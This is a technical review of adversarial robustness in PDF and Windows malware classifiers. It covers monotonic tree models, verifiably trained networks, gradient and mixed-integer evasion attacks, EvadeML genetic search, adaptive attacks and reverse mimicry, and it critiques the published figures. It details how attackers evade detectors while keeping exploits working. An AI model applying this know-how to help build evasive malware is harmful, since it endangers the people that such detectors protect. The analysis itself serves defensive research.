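A monotonic classifier's score f can never fall when a feature rises, so if no feature is lower in x′ than in x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed monotonic classification as a defence for detectors of malicious Windows programs. They trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, with software that forbids any split in which a higher feature value would lower the score.

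The defence works only if attackers can't easily lower the features, so Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features and kept eight. They had to invert some features. For example, an attacker can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. On a collection of 1.1 million programs, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector that used all the features. Incer and colleagues call this difference the cost of security.

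Chen and colleagues trained monotonic models on Hidost features, with 10 to 2,000 trees. Insertion requires no interval analysis for these models, because properties B, D and E hold for every malicious file that the model detects, including untested files. VRA is weaker in this respect because it measures how often a property holds on test files, and malware changes over time, as Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. They also consider monotonicity too narrow to cover some kinds of evasion.

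The published insertion VRA of 99.04% for the 100-tree model is slightly too low because it is the model's accuracy on all test files, including benign ones. That accuracy corresponds to 59 errors in 6,146 files, of which 48 are false positives, based on the model's false positive rate. The model therefore missed 11 malicious files, so its true insertion VRA is about 99.68%.

Monotonic models do poorly against deletion. Their score is lowest when the attacker deletes everything allowed, so testing the removal of each whole subtree determines exactly whether property A holds for a file. It holds for 7.67% of files with the 100-tree model. For the rest, removing one whole subtree changes the verdict to benign. Using 2,000 trees raises the figure only to 8.78%, and when the attacker can delete from two subtrees, it is zero for every monotonic model.

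Many of these deletions would destroy the exploit, so 7.67% does not predict how often real attacks would fail. It does show that the model can lose little evidence before it misses malware. Microsoft explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. In a PDF, moving a script from one trigger to another may be enough.

### Does newer work on monotonic detectors change the comparison?

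Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. If so, the weakness to deletion would come from the Hidost features, not from monotonicity, and a monotonic model with better features could match any verifiably trained network.

The theorem is less helpful than this suggests. Its proof builds the transformed features from the robust detector's scores, so a designer must already have that detector. The theorem's definition of robustness also lets the attacker repeat the allowed edits without limit. Repeated insertion in one subtree at a time amounts to property E. Repeated deletion eventually empties the file, so a detector that resisted it and caught any malware would have to flag an empty document. The definition excludes the guarantees of Robust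 A+B, which cover changes to only one subtree.

The practical idea of merging interchangeable features is more promising. If an attacker can swap one Windows function for an equivalent one, the swap can lower a feature that records only the original function, but not one that counts either function. Similarly, a PDF detector could replace its separate features for scripts at different triggers with one that records a script at any of them, so that moving a script between triggers wouldn't change the feature's value.

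Gimenez and colleagues tested their ideas only on Windows programs, with eight attacks on 200 malicious samples per model. With 40 hand-picked features that are hard to lower, monotonic boosted trees withstood every attack. Their detection score was 76.2%, against 92.3% for ordinary boosted trees, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. With a standard feature set that attackers can lower, the monotonic trees withstood the attacks on 73.5% of samples, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary trees. Monotonicity gave no protection with those features, which agrees with the PDF result for deletion.

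More recent work has reduced the performance loss from monotonicity but has not removed this limitation. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a monotonic detector for Android apps that no attack evaded by adding code. Its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 38.4%, compared with 23.9% for monotonic boosted trees and 48.1% for their own model without the constraint. They treat the removal of malicious features as an open problem.

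### Joining two detectors

Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a program if either the monotonic detector or an ordinary one flagged it. Together, the two detectors caught 73% of malware, and for 56% no amount of added material could prevent detection.

Joining two PDF detectors in the same way gives a pair with at least the higher of their two VRAs for every property, because if one detector calls everything in a box malicious, so does the pair. Robust A joined with the 100-tree monotonic model would have at least 99.77% for A, 89.43% for C and about 99.68% for B, D and E. That beats Robust A+B+E on all five properties, with a false positive rate of at most 2.1%, compared with 1.89% for Robust A+B+E. Robust A joined with Robust B would likewise beat Robust A+B on every property for which Robust A+B has a nonzero VRA. Chen and colleagues did not test such pairs.

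Despite these figures, the pairs would not be harder to evade in practice. An attacker could delete part of the script's subtree to get past the monotonic model and paste in benign pages to get past Robust A. Each edit alone fails against the pair, but the two together may succeed, and none of the five properties covers both at once. A network trained jointly on A and B might or might not cope better with such combinations. VRA can't settle this, so the researchers also tested against attackers who can combine any edits.

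## Unbounded attacks on feature vectors

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can search for ways to evade it without editing a PDF. The attacker starts with a malicious file's feature vector and flips features between 0 and 1 until the classifier labels the vector benign. Chen and colleagues ran one such attack on the neural networks and another on the monotonic tree models. Both attacks can flip any of the 3,514 features, so they can insert and delete in every subtree at once.

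### The greedy attack on neural networks

The attack on the networks uses the same greedy search as the bounded attacks, without their limits. At each step it calculates the slope of the score for each feature and flips the feature with the largest predicted drop in score. A negative slope favours inserting a missing path, and a positive slope favours deleting one that is present. Chen and colleagues ran their attack until every file evaded detection or it reached 200,000 iterations.

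| Network | Changed features at which ERA reaches 0 | ERA at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 19 | 0% |
| Robust A | 36 | 0% |
| Robust A+B+E | 68 | 0% |
| Robust D | Never | 0.03% |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | Never | 0.32% |
| Robust A+B | Never | 7.38% |

The last three percentages correspond to 1, 11 and 252 of the 3,416 test files. The gap of about 7 percentage points between Robust A+B and the best baseline is one of the main results given in the paper's abstract.

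### Why the 7-point advantage is not real

The bounded attack for property E, which can only insert, had already evaded Robust A+B on every test file. For each of the 252 surviving files, insertions alone can therefore produce a vector that the network labels benign. An unbounded attacker can make the same insertions, so the true share of files that withstand an unbounded attack is zero for Robust A+B, as it is for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their tables.

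The ERA of Robust A+B stopped changing after 60 of the 200,000 iterations, so the 7.38% probably reflects a greedy search that got stuck.

It may seem odd that an attack with more freedom finds less, but a network with two features shows how this can happen. Let x and y record two paths that the malicious file lacks, and let the score be

s = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.25 − 0.5y

The file starts at x = y = 0 with a score of 0.25. The slope is −1 for x and −0.5 for y, so the attack inserts x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the score dips and then returns to 0.25, and the slope for x at that point is +1. Deleting x is now predicted to lower the score by 1, and inserting y by only 0.5. The attack therefore deletes x, returns to its starting point and repeats these two moves forever. An attack that can only insert can't undo its first move, so it inserts y next, and the score falls to −0.25.

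Chen and colleagues don't report what their search did on the 252 files, so a cycle like this is only one possible explanation. The search would also stall at a vector where every slope is 0. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), a catalogue of such faults, includes cases in which evading inputs exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them.

An attacker who may flip every feature can evade any useful classifier by copying the feature vector of a benign file. For this reason, the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting how much an unbounded attack had to change, not how often it succeeded, and allowing larger changes until the attack always succeeds. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an image defence that failed this check. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when allowed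 to change pixels by twice their full range. A better attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

The number of changed features is therefore the more useful result. The greedy attack needed up to 68 flips for Robust A+B+E and up to 19 for the ordinary network, which is some evidence that robust training helped. But each figure is for the most resistant file only, and a better attack might need fewer flips. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that two established attacks designed to change few pixels often failed on defended image models, while a new attack almost always succeeded.

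Robust A+B looks less impressive by this measure. The attack evaded it on 3,056 files within 15 flips, leaving 360 files (10.54%), and evaded it on only 108 of those in the rest of the run.

### The exact attack on tree models

Gradients can't guide an attack on decision trees, because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. For the monotonic models, Chen and colleagues used a method from *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015). It expresses evasion as a mixed-integer linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers.

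Suppose a malicious file has the paths /OpenAction/JS, /Names/JavaScript and /OpenAction/S, and a monotonic model has two trees. The first tree adds 2 to the score if /OpenAction/JS or /Names/JavaScript is present and subtracts 2 otherwise. The second adds 1 if /OpenAction/S is present and subtracts 1 otherwise. The file's score is 3.

Let p1, p2 and p3 be the new values of the three features, in that order. Each leaf, or end point, of a tree also has a variable, which is 1 if the new vector ends up at that leaf and 0 otherwise. The first tree has leaves a, b and c, and the second has d and e. The solver then works on this program:

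```
minimise    (1 - p1) + (1 - p2) + (1 - p3)

subject to  a + b + c = 1        one leaf in the first tree
            d + e = 1            one leaf in the second tree
            a = p1               /OpenAction/JS is present
            b <= p2              only /Names/JavaScript is present
            c <= 1 - p2          neither script is present
            d = p3               /OpenAction/S is present
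            2a + 2b - 2c + d - e <= 0    the verdict is benign
```

The solution with the fewest changes deletes both scripts and keeps /OpenAction/S. It takes two changes and gives a score of −1. A greedy attack would first delete /OpenAction/S, because no other single deletion lowers the score. It would then still have to delete both scripts, making three changes in total.

The program finds the smallest number of changes, and if it has no solution, no evading vector exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls it the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles for this reason. It can be slow because the underlying problem is NP-complete, as Kantchelian and colleagues prove. On one digit classifier that they had hardened against evasion, their solver had not finished after a day.

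By contrast, the solver evaded all four monotonic PDF models on every one of the 3,416 test files. It needed at most 6 changes for the 10-tree model and at most 15 for the others. Using more than 100 trees didn't make the models harder to evade. Insertions can't lower a monotonic model's score, so the evasions with the fewest changes consist entirely of deletions.

Chen and colleagues compare these results with the 10.54% of files that Robust A+B still detects after 15 feature changes, and conclude that Robust A+B is more robust. The comparison is unfair to the tree models, because the attack on them was exact and the attack on the network was greedy. When Kantchelian and colleagues compared model types, they marked which results were optimal and which, including those for neural networks, were only "best effort". A mixed-integer program can also represent a ReLU network, so an exact attack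 on Robust A+B is possible in principle and might leave fewer than 10.54% of the files detected.

### Turning vectors back into PDFs

A vector that evades the classifier is useful to an attacker only if some working malicious file produces it. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes the difficulty of turning features back into a program as the inverse mapping problem. Feature extraction discards information, so there is no general way to reverse it.

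Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild PDFs for 495 of the malicious files. They chose files whose network activity they could detect in a sandbox, an isolated machine that opens a file and records what it does. For each flipped feature, they either deleted the corresponding object or inserted one from a benign file, choosing the object with the fewest children. They then extracted the features of the new PDF, classified it and ran it in the sandbox.

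The 13 neural networks had an average ERA of 0.62% on the feature vectors themselves, and the monotonic models had an ERA of 0%. The table gives the ERA, in per cent, on the rebuilt files. In the last column, an evasion counts only if the rebuilt file is still malicious.

| Model | Rebuilt PDFs | Rebuilt PDFs that must still be malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 28.48 | 98.78 |
| Robust A | 2.02 | 90.71 |
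| Robust B | 88.28 | 100 |
| Robust C | 5.86 | 74.55 |
| Robust A+B | 99.8 | 100 |
| Robust A+B+E | 40.61 | 87.88 |
| Average of all 13 neural networks | 35.23 | 94.25 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 0 | 100 |

The average rises from 0.62% to 35.23% because an attacker can't change features independently in a real file. One evasion of the 10-tree model deletes /Root/Names/JavaScript/Names and the /Filter entry of the script beneath it, but leaves the script's path in place. No PDF has that combination, since the script's path runs through the deleted object. Deleting the object from a real file also removes everything below it, except what other objects refer to. Inserting an object likewise requires its parents and may add children. The rebuilt file therefore often has a different vector from the one the attack produced. The attack stops as soon as the verdict changes, so a small difference in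 the vector can change the verdict back.

The figure rises further to 94.25% because the attack often destroys the exploit. The ordinary network labelled 354 of the 495 rebuilt files benign, but only 6 of those were still malicious. No evasion of the monotonic models worked, because the solver always deleted the exploit.

These high figures are weak evidence of security. The ordinary network has a higher ERA in the last column than Robust A+B+E, which missed 60 working malicious files. Training on three robustness properties is unlikely to have made the network ten times easier to evade. More likely, training affects which edits the attack uses. The four networks trained only on deletion score between 74.55% and 92.93% in the last column, while the four trained only on property B or D score at least 99.6%. If a network resists deletion, the attack has to insert, which tends to leave the exploit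 intact, whereas a network that resists insertion forces the attack to delete, which tends to break it. This is an inference from the pattern, and Robust E, which was also trained only on insertion but has an ERA of 88.28%, doesn't fit.

An attacker who wanted working malware would choose different edits. Kantchelian and colleagues note that their program can include constraints between features. For example, it could require every path's parent to be present and forbid changes to the features that record the exploit. Chen and colleagues mention no such constraints.

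### Does robustness on vectors carry over to files?

Chen and colleagues argue that resisting attacks that don't produce real files is as important as resisting those that do. In support, they cite *Improving robustness of ML classifiers against realizable evasion attacks using conserved features*, by Tong, Li and colleagues, as showing that robustness to feature-space attacks can generalise to real ones, but that paper's findings are more qualified.

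Tong and colleagues tested four PDF detectors, all support vector machines. The 2013 design and the later Hidost, here with 961 features, used structural paths. The other two used 135 of PDFrate's features, one as numbers and the other reduced to zeros and ones. They hardened each detector by attacking the malicious training files, adding the evading vectors to the training data as malware, retraining, and repeating.

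Their feature-space attack minimised the detector's score plus a penalty for moving away from the original vector. It changed one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarted from several random points, which made it less likely to get stuck. For comparison, they also retrained on working files from the automated search by Xu and colleagues. They then ran that search against every detector, starting from 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives the resulting ERA in per cent.

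| Detector | Original | Retrained on working files | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 design | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFrate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not applicable |
| PDFrate, binary | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

Retraining on feature vectors helped all the vulnerable detectors, and for numerical PDFrate it worked better than retraining on real files. But the two structure-based detectors, which are the most like Chen and colleagues' networks, were still open to working attacks on 38% and 30% of the files.

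The last column shows the effect of preventing the feature-space attack from changing conserved features, which are those the exploit depends on. To find them, Tong and colleagues deleted each object from a malicious file and ran the modified file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they tried replacing the object with a benign one, and counted the feature as conserved only if that stopped the behaviour too. When a feature was conserved in some files but not in others, they dropped it if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

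This left eight conserved features for the 2013 design: /Pages, /OpenAction with its /JS and /S entries, and four nested paths from /Names down to /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS. A detector that used only these eight withstood the search completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%. The conserved features work better as a limit on the attack used in training than as the only features used for detection. The choice of which features to fix also matters, since fixing only the ones that involve JavaScript gave an ERA of 100% for the 2013 design but only 53% for Hidost.

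In further tests of generalisation, MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add, reduced most of the detectors retrained on working files to an ERA of 0%, while the detectors retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. Training on vectors can therefore protect against a wider range of attacks than training on one real attack. For structure-based detectors, though, this evidence comes from models trained with conserved features fixed, and Chen and colleagues trained their networks without that constraint.

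The proofs don't depend on the answer to this question, because each proof covers every real file whose vector lies in its box. Retraining offers no such guarantee, and its attack penalizes distance, so it tends to avoid large edits such as pasting in a long document.

Recent work on other kinds of malware supports this caution. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training against a gradient attack on features did not consistently help against MalGuise, an attack that modifies actual malware, and that training against MalGuise gave no protection against the gradient attack. For PDFs, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that a feature-flipping gradient attack reduced the ERA of the released Robust A+B+E to 0% but left Tong and colleagues' conserved-feature model at 94%. That 94% too may partly reflect a search that got stuck.

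## Genetic search and reverse mimicry: attacks that produce working malicious files

The attacks on feature vectors usually produced broken files because they included no check that the exploit still ran. An attacker can avoid this by editing the PDF itself and testing every version. Xu and colleagues automated that process in 2016 with EvadeML, which searches for working malware that the classifier labels benign.

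### How EvadeML searches

EvadeML uses genetic programming, a search method that makes many random variants, keeps the most promising ones and varies them again. It starts from one malicious PDF, called the seed, and repeats four steps.

1. It mutates the file to make 48 variants. Each object has a 10% chance of a mutation, which is a deletion, an insertion or a replacement. New material comes from benign PDFs.
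2. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the score.
3. It opens every variant in a sandbox and records which hosts and web addresses the file tries to contact. The seeds all try to download further malware, so a variant that makes the same contacts as its seed still works.
4. It selects the variants from which the next round will start.

The search stops when a working variant gets a benign verdict, or after 20 rounds.

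The search selects variants by a number called fitness. When the target is Hidost, a working variant's fitness is its classifier score with the sign reversed, so fitness rises as the variant looks more benign. A variant that no longer works gets the lowest possible fitness, whatever its score. Suppose a seed scores 3. One variant scores 2.1 and still works, while another scores −0.5 but no longer contacts its server. Hidost classifies the second variant as benign, but it is useless to the attacker, so the search drops it and continues from the first.

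The search replaces each broken variant with the original seed, the best variant so far, or the best variant from the previous round, because further random edits are unlikely to repair an exploit. It also stores sequences of mutations that worked on one seed and tries them early in the search on the next seed.

The attacker needs only the classifier's score for each file and a rough idea of what kind of features it uses, not its weights or training data. Xu and colleagues assume that the classifier stays the same during the search, which is guaranteed if the attacker has a copy.

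### Results on 500 malicious files

Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 malicious PDFs from Contagio and ended with 500 seeds. They excluded most of the others because the files showed no network activity in the sandbox, which ran an old version of Adobe Reader. Together, the 500 seeds exploit only two vulnerabilities, so they are much less varied than one might expect from a set of that size.

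EvadeML evaded both PDFrate and the 2013 version of Hidost on every seed, using one desktop computer.

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds evaded | 500 | 500 |
| Working variants that evaded the classifier | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per seed | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Seeds for which these variants also evaded the other classifier | 2 | 388 |

The last row shows that an attacker with access only to Hidost could have evaded PDFrate on 388 of the 500 seeds without querying PDFrate, so hiding its scores would not have prevented these evasions.

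Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them and 2,077 did both. Almost three-quarters of the successful variants therefore combined edits in a way that none of the five robustness properties covers.

*Improving robustness* corrects the earlier Hidost results, reporting that a flaw in EvadeML's feature extraction had given the classifier the wrong feature vectors. After fixing the flaw, Tong and colleagues found that the 2013 design withstood the search on 16% of 100 test seeds, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 0%. The flaw may also explain why Hidost detected only 502 of 1,384 unmodified candidate seeds, although its developers had measured a detection rate above 99%.

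### A stronger search against the robust networks

Chen and colleagues improved EvadeML before using it on their own networks, but kept its population size, mutation rate and limit of 20 rounds. They used the 495 of the 500 seeds whose behaviour their sandbox could recognise.

They first changed the fitness function to the logarithm of the benign probability minus the logarithm of the malicious one, which equals −s, the network's score with the sign reversed. The logarithms help the search detect small improvements when the network is confident and its probabilities barely change. At s = 20 and s = 19, the malicious probability differs from 1 by only a few billionths, which can be lost to rounding, but the fitness differs by a full point.

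The second change made insertions more useful by choosing benign material that would alter the Hidost features. The original program often produced different files with identical features, so the classifier gave them all the same score. Finally, the researchers brought back a mixture of earlier variants during selection so that the population would not consist of near-copies of a single file.

The improved search evaded four models on all 495 seeds. The table's columns for changed features show how many features the search had to change to evade a model on at least one seed and on every seed.

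| Model | Changed features, easiest seed | Changed features, all seeds | Mutations, all seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Ensemble A+B | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

These successes are consistent with the proofs for Robust A+B. The proofs of A and B failed on at most 289 test files combined, so at least 206 of the 495 seeds had proofs of both. The search evaded the network on those seeds too, which it could do by changing several subtrees or by mixing insertions with deletions.

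The same search was ineffective against the monotonic model and Robust A+B+E. Deletion helped against both models, but the search sometimes deleted the exploit.

### Where "21 times" and "3.6 times" come from

According to the paper's abstract, attackers need up to 21 times more mutations to evade the robust model. This figure is based on the 43 mutations needed for Robust A+B and the 2 needed for the ordinary network, a ratio of 21.5. The claim of 3.6 times as many changed features is based on the ratio of 475 to 133.

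Both ratios use the weakest model as the baseline and the hardest seed for each model. Against Ensemble A+B, the most resistant of the other three models in the table, the ratios fall to 6.1 for mutations and 1.6 for features. The hardest seed also takes more mutations than a typical one. Fifteen mutations were enough to evade Robust A+B on 63% of the seeds, and the median was 11. For the ordinary network, one mutation was enough on all but about 2 of the 495 seeds, so the ratio of the medians is 11.

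All of these comparisons clearly show that robust training made the network harder for this search to evade, but they don't show how much harder it made an attacker's work.

### What does a mutation cost?

A mutation can delete one number or insert a whole branch of a benign document, and the attacker's program does both with equal ease. So although a single mutation was usually enough to evade the ordinary network, every successful variant had at least 49 changed features.

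Many mutations also do nothing useful, but an attacker has no reason to look for a shorter sequence. The longest sequence that EvadeML found against Hidost had 85 operations but changed only 23 features, in eight subtrees. Xu and colleagues concluded that a sequence's length is not a good measure of an evasion's complexity, since 23 operations would have worked just as well.

The number of changed features has a similar weakness, because the search may change far more features than evasion requires. The greedy attack on feature vectors evaded the ordinary network on every file with at most 19 changes, while the genetic search's smallest success took 49. Some of the greedy attack's vectors correspond to no working file, so 19 isn't the true minimum for real PDFs either.

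Running time is a closer measure of an attacker's effort. Using a desktop computer with 32 virtual machines, Chen and colleagues needed between three days and two weeks to evade each of the four models on all the seeds, or between 9 and 41 minutes per seed. Even if Robust A+B was the slowest to evade and the ordinary network the fastest, the robust network took less than five times as long, not 21 times.

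An attacker can also reuse a sequence of mutations on many files. Against Hidost, one sequence of 61 mutations worked on 334 of the 500 seeds. Applying a known sequence to another malicious file takes seconds, plus the time to check that the file still works.

Still, the number of mutations gives some indication of how difficult the search is. Suppose each mutation has an 80% chance of leaving the exploit intact. If an attacker made all the changes before testing the file, 2 mutations would leave a working exploit 64% of the time, but 43 mutations would do so about once in 15,000 attempts. A genetic search tests the file as it goes. If every intact mutation also brings the file closer to a benign verdict, the search needs only about 54 attempts to accumulate 43 good mutations.

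The search therefore depends on score changes that show gradual progress. If useful edits each lower the score on their own, finding a longer sequence takes only a little more effort, but the effort can rise steeply if several edits must occur together before the score drops. A defence that removes these gradual score changes may stop a genetic search without eliminating the evasive files.

In *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) note that genetic search needs a great many queries and sandbox runs. They add that this may not matter to someone whose only aim is a successful attack, but it makes the method unsuitable when time, computing power or access to the classifier is limited. A mail provider that blocks a sender after ten suspicious files would be difficult to attack directly this way, although an attacker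 with a copy of the model would not face that limit.

### One adaptive attack for each defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design the search around it. Chen and colleagues did this for the three models that had been most resistant, writing a different version of the attack for each.

An attacker has to remove something to evade the monotonic model, but removing the exploit would make the file harmless. The researchers therefore added an operation to the search that moves the exploit elsewhere in the file while preserving most of the references it needs, and combined this with deletion. One such move evaded the 100-tree model on about 70% of the seeds. The attack evaded the model on every seed by changing at most 10 features, and changed only one on the easiest seed.

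Robust A+B was trained against changes in one subtree, so the researchers used a search that spread changes across different subtrees. It recorded where it had already inserted and deleted, and prioritized other subtrees for the next edits.

| Attack on Robust A+B | Median mutations | Median changed features | Changed features, easiest seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improved genetic search | 11 | 228 | 159 |
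| Version that spreads edits over subtrees | 8 | 289 | 263 |

The adaptive attack used 27% fewer mutations but changed 27% more features, probably because spreading the edits out made each mutation affect more features. That is no disadvantage to an attacker who doesn't care how much of the document changes. The two counts can't both measure the attacker's effort, and neither shows whether the adaptive search finished sooner.

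The paper also compares the two adaptive attacks, and reports that evading Robust A+B took 3.7 times more mutations than evading the monotonic model and changed 10 times as many features. The feature ratio seems too low. Every evasion of Robust A+B changed at least 263 features, and no evasion of the monotonic model needed more than 10, so the ratio should be at least 26. The mutation counts are also hard to compare, because moving an exploit counts as one mutation but has the effect of several.

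Against Robust A+B+E, the researchers combined moving the exploit with spreading the other edits. After three weeks, the network still detected 44% of the seeds. The successful evasions used up to 14 mutations.

### Resistance or a stalled search?

The 44% is the best result for any model against an attack that adapts to the defence and produces working files. It could mean that these files are hard to disguise from Robust A+B+E, or that the search was poor at disguising them.

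Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that the attack was "stuck at premature convergence" and needed further improvement to evade the model fully. Premature convergence means that the variants in a population have become so similar that new mutations no longer produce better ones. They had intended their improved selection method to prevent this.

Three weeks is also only enough time for roughly two full searches per seed. Xu and colleagues tested about 1,000 files an hour with 16 virtual machines. At the same speed per machine, 32 of them would test about a million files in three weeks, or 2,000 per seed, and one full search of 20 rounds tests up to 960 variants. Difficult seeds would get somewhat more than two searches because the easy ones finish early.

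Genetic search can stall on this network. When Liu and colleagues attacked the released Robust A+B+E through its feature vectors, a genetic search left 81% of the files detected, even though a gradient attack found evasive vectors for all of them. Those vectors may not all correspond to working PDFs, but a genetic search's failure to find such PDFs is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

Running a stalled search for longer may not reveal a detector's remaining weaknesses, because a plateau shows only that this particular search has stopped finding evasions. After Tong and colleagues retrained the 2013 design on files from EvadeML, allowing the search more generations made little difference. Yet most of the detectors they retrained this way failed badly against MalGAN.

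The resistance may be real, since the same kind of search, on the same seeds, finished with four other models in two weeks or less. Robust A+B+E is also the only network in this comparison that was trained against both deletion and unlimited insertion, so the attacker has fewer easy first steps. Both explanations are probably partly right. Training on the three properties removed many of the small improvements that a genetic search follows, which makes evasion harder for attackers who use one, but the share of files that no attacker could disguise may be far below 44%. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues say that unbounded attackers "can always evade the classifier".

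When Xu and colleagues introduced EvadeML, they warned that its search can show that a classifier is not robust but can't show that it is, because a better search or a person working by hand might succeed where EvadeML fails.

### Mimicry and reverse mimicry

EvadeML starts from malware and searches for a version that appears benign. Other attacks copy content between files instead of searching. In a mimicry attack, the attacker adds the contents of a benign document to a malicious file. In reverse mimicry, the attacker inserts a malicious payload into a benign document, changing as little else as possible. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced reverse mimicry as a way to evade detectors that analyze a PDF's structure.

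Either way, the attacker ends up with a file that contains both an exploit and a benign document, so the two methods can seem equivalent. The features show the difference. Let M be the set of listed paths in a malicious file, P the smaller set that comes from its payload, and B the set in a benign document. Ignoring complications such as shared objects, the resulting files have these paths:

mimicry: M ∪ B

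reverse mimicry: P ∪ B

Suppose the malicious file has 100 listed paths, 5 of them from the payload. The benign document has 800 paths, including 60 of the malicious file's other 95 but none from the payload. The mimicry file has 840 paths, including all 100 from the malicious file. The reverse-mimicry file has 805 paths. It lacks 35 of the malicious file's 100 and differs from the benign document in only 5 features.

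Those 35 paths often help a classifier even though they are harmless themselves. They may come from the tool that generated the malware or from its author's habits. Mimicry keeps all these traces in the file and tries to outweigh them, while reverse mimicry omits them.

The best-known robustness result for Hidost comes from Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry test, in which adding benign features to complete malicious files raised misses only from 28 to 30. The test didn't cover payloads placed in a benign document without the rest of the malicious file.

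The test may also have been a weak mimicry attack, because it used the same benign file every time, whereas EvadeML could choose what to add and measure the effect on the score. The 761 variants that evaded Hidost by addition alone suggest that a selective attacker didn't need deletion, although the flaw in feature extraction makes that number uncertain.

Reverse mimicry needs no access to the classifier's weights or scores. The attacker only needs a document that the classifier is likely to accept, and almost any benign document will do. The survey by Maiorca and colleagues describes tests of several detectors on files with three kinds of payload, 500 files of each kind: a script, an executable program and a second PDF. Each detector had strengths, but none caught all three kinds effectively. One did well on embedded PDFs because it extracted the inner file and analysed it separately. Examining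 the outer document's structural paths can't replace that analysis.

### 250 payloads in a benign document

Chen and colleagues built their own reverse-mimicry files from the seeds they had used for the genetic attacks. They used an analysis tool to find the suspicious objects in each seed, then transferred these objects to a benign PDF. Only 250 of the files still acted maliciously in the sandbox, because some payloads depended on other objects that the tool had missed.

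| Model | Files detected, out of 250 | ERA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0 | 0% |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 0 | 0% |
| Ensemble A+B | 0 | 0% |
| Robust A+B | 0 | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 122 | 48.8% |
| Robust A+B+E | 127 | 50.8% |

Robust A+B, which took up to 43 mutations to evade in the genetic attack, failed on every file in this one. This attack used no search and was the same for all six models. An attacker who can choose a method will choose this one, so the high mutation counts for Robust A+B are a poor measure of the effort a sensible attacker would need.

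The paper presents Robust A+B+E's 2-point lead over the monotonic model as an advantage of verifiable training, but the lead amounts to five files. In the case most favourable to Robust A+B+E, it detected every file that the monotonic model did and five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in 16. Any other overlap between the two sets of detected files would make the evidence weaker. The researchers also chose the benign document that held the payloads, and a different document might have reversed the order. It is reasonable to conclude that the two models did about equally well. Liu and colleagues ran their own test of the released network and likewise found that it caught just over half of the reverse-mimicry files.

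In this comparison, only the two models trained to resist unlimited insertion detected anything. This training makes a model rely less on the absence of benign content and more on what is present, including traces of the payload, which helps even when the file began as a benign document.

Reverse mimicry also affects how to interpret the 44% from the genetic attack. The 250 payloads came from the same seed collection, and Robust A+B+E missed 123 of them. Some of those 123 may belong to seeds on which the genetic search failed. An attacker can try both methods on each file and use whichever works.

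### Why the five properties give no guarantee here

The mimicry file in the example has all 100 of the original paths, so it lies in the malicious file's property E box. If E is proven for the malicious file, the attack must fail.

The reverse-mimicry file lacks 35 of the original malicious file's paths, so it lies outside every insertion box for that file. It also has hundreds of paths that the original lacked, so it lies outside every deletion box. Even a VRA of 100% on all five properties would therefore not show whether the classifier detects it.

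One exception arises when the defender has a very small malicious file whose only listed paths are the five from the payload. The reverse-mimicry file contains all five, so it lies in the small file's property E box, and a proof of E for the small file covers it. A monotonic model gives the same guarantee for any payload whose paths alone produce a malicious verdict. A designer could extend the training by stripping malicious files down to their payloads and training for property E on what remains, instead of on the complete files. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, and the resulting boxes would be larger than the ones they used, since fewer features would stay fixed at 1.

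They proposed training properties for benign files instead, including resistance to small insertions. A property that required benign documents to keep their benign verdict after any insertion would help the attacker, because a reverse-mimicry attack is meant to preserve that verdict. A useful property would have to require the classifier to label a benign document malicious once it contains an exploit.

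Such a property requires describing an exploit in terms of features, and Hidost's features don't always make that possible. They record that a script is present but not what it does, so a harmless form with a script may have exactly the same listed paths as a benign document with a malicious script inside it. The classifier then either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

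## False alarms and the 2025 re-test on newer files

Chen and colleagues tested every model on the same 2,698 benign PDFs from Contagio, so each false positive rate in their paper represents a small number of files.

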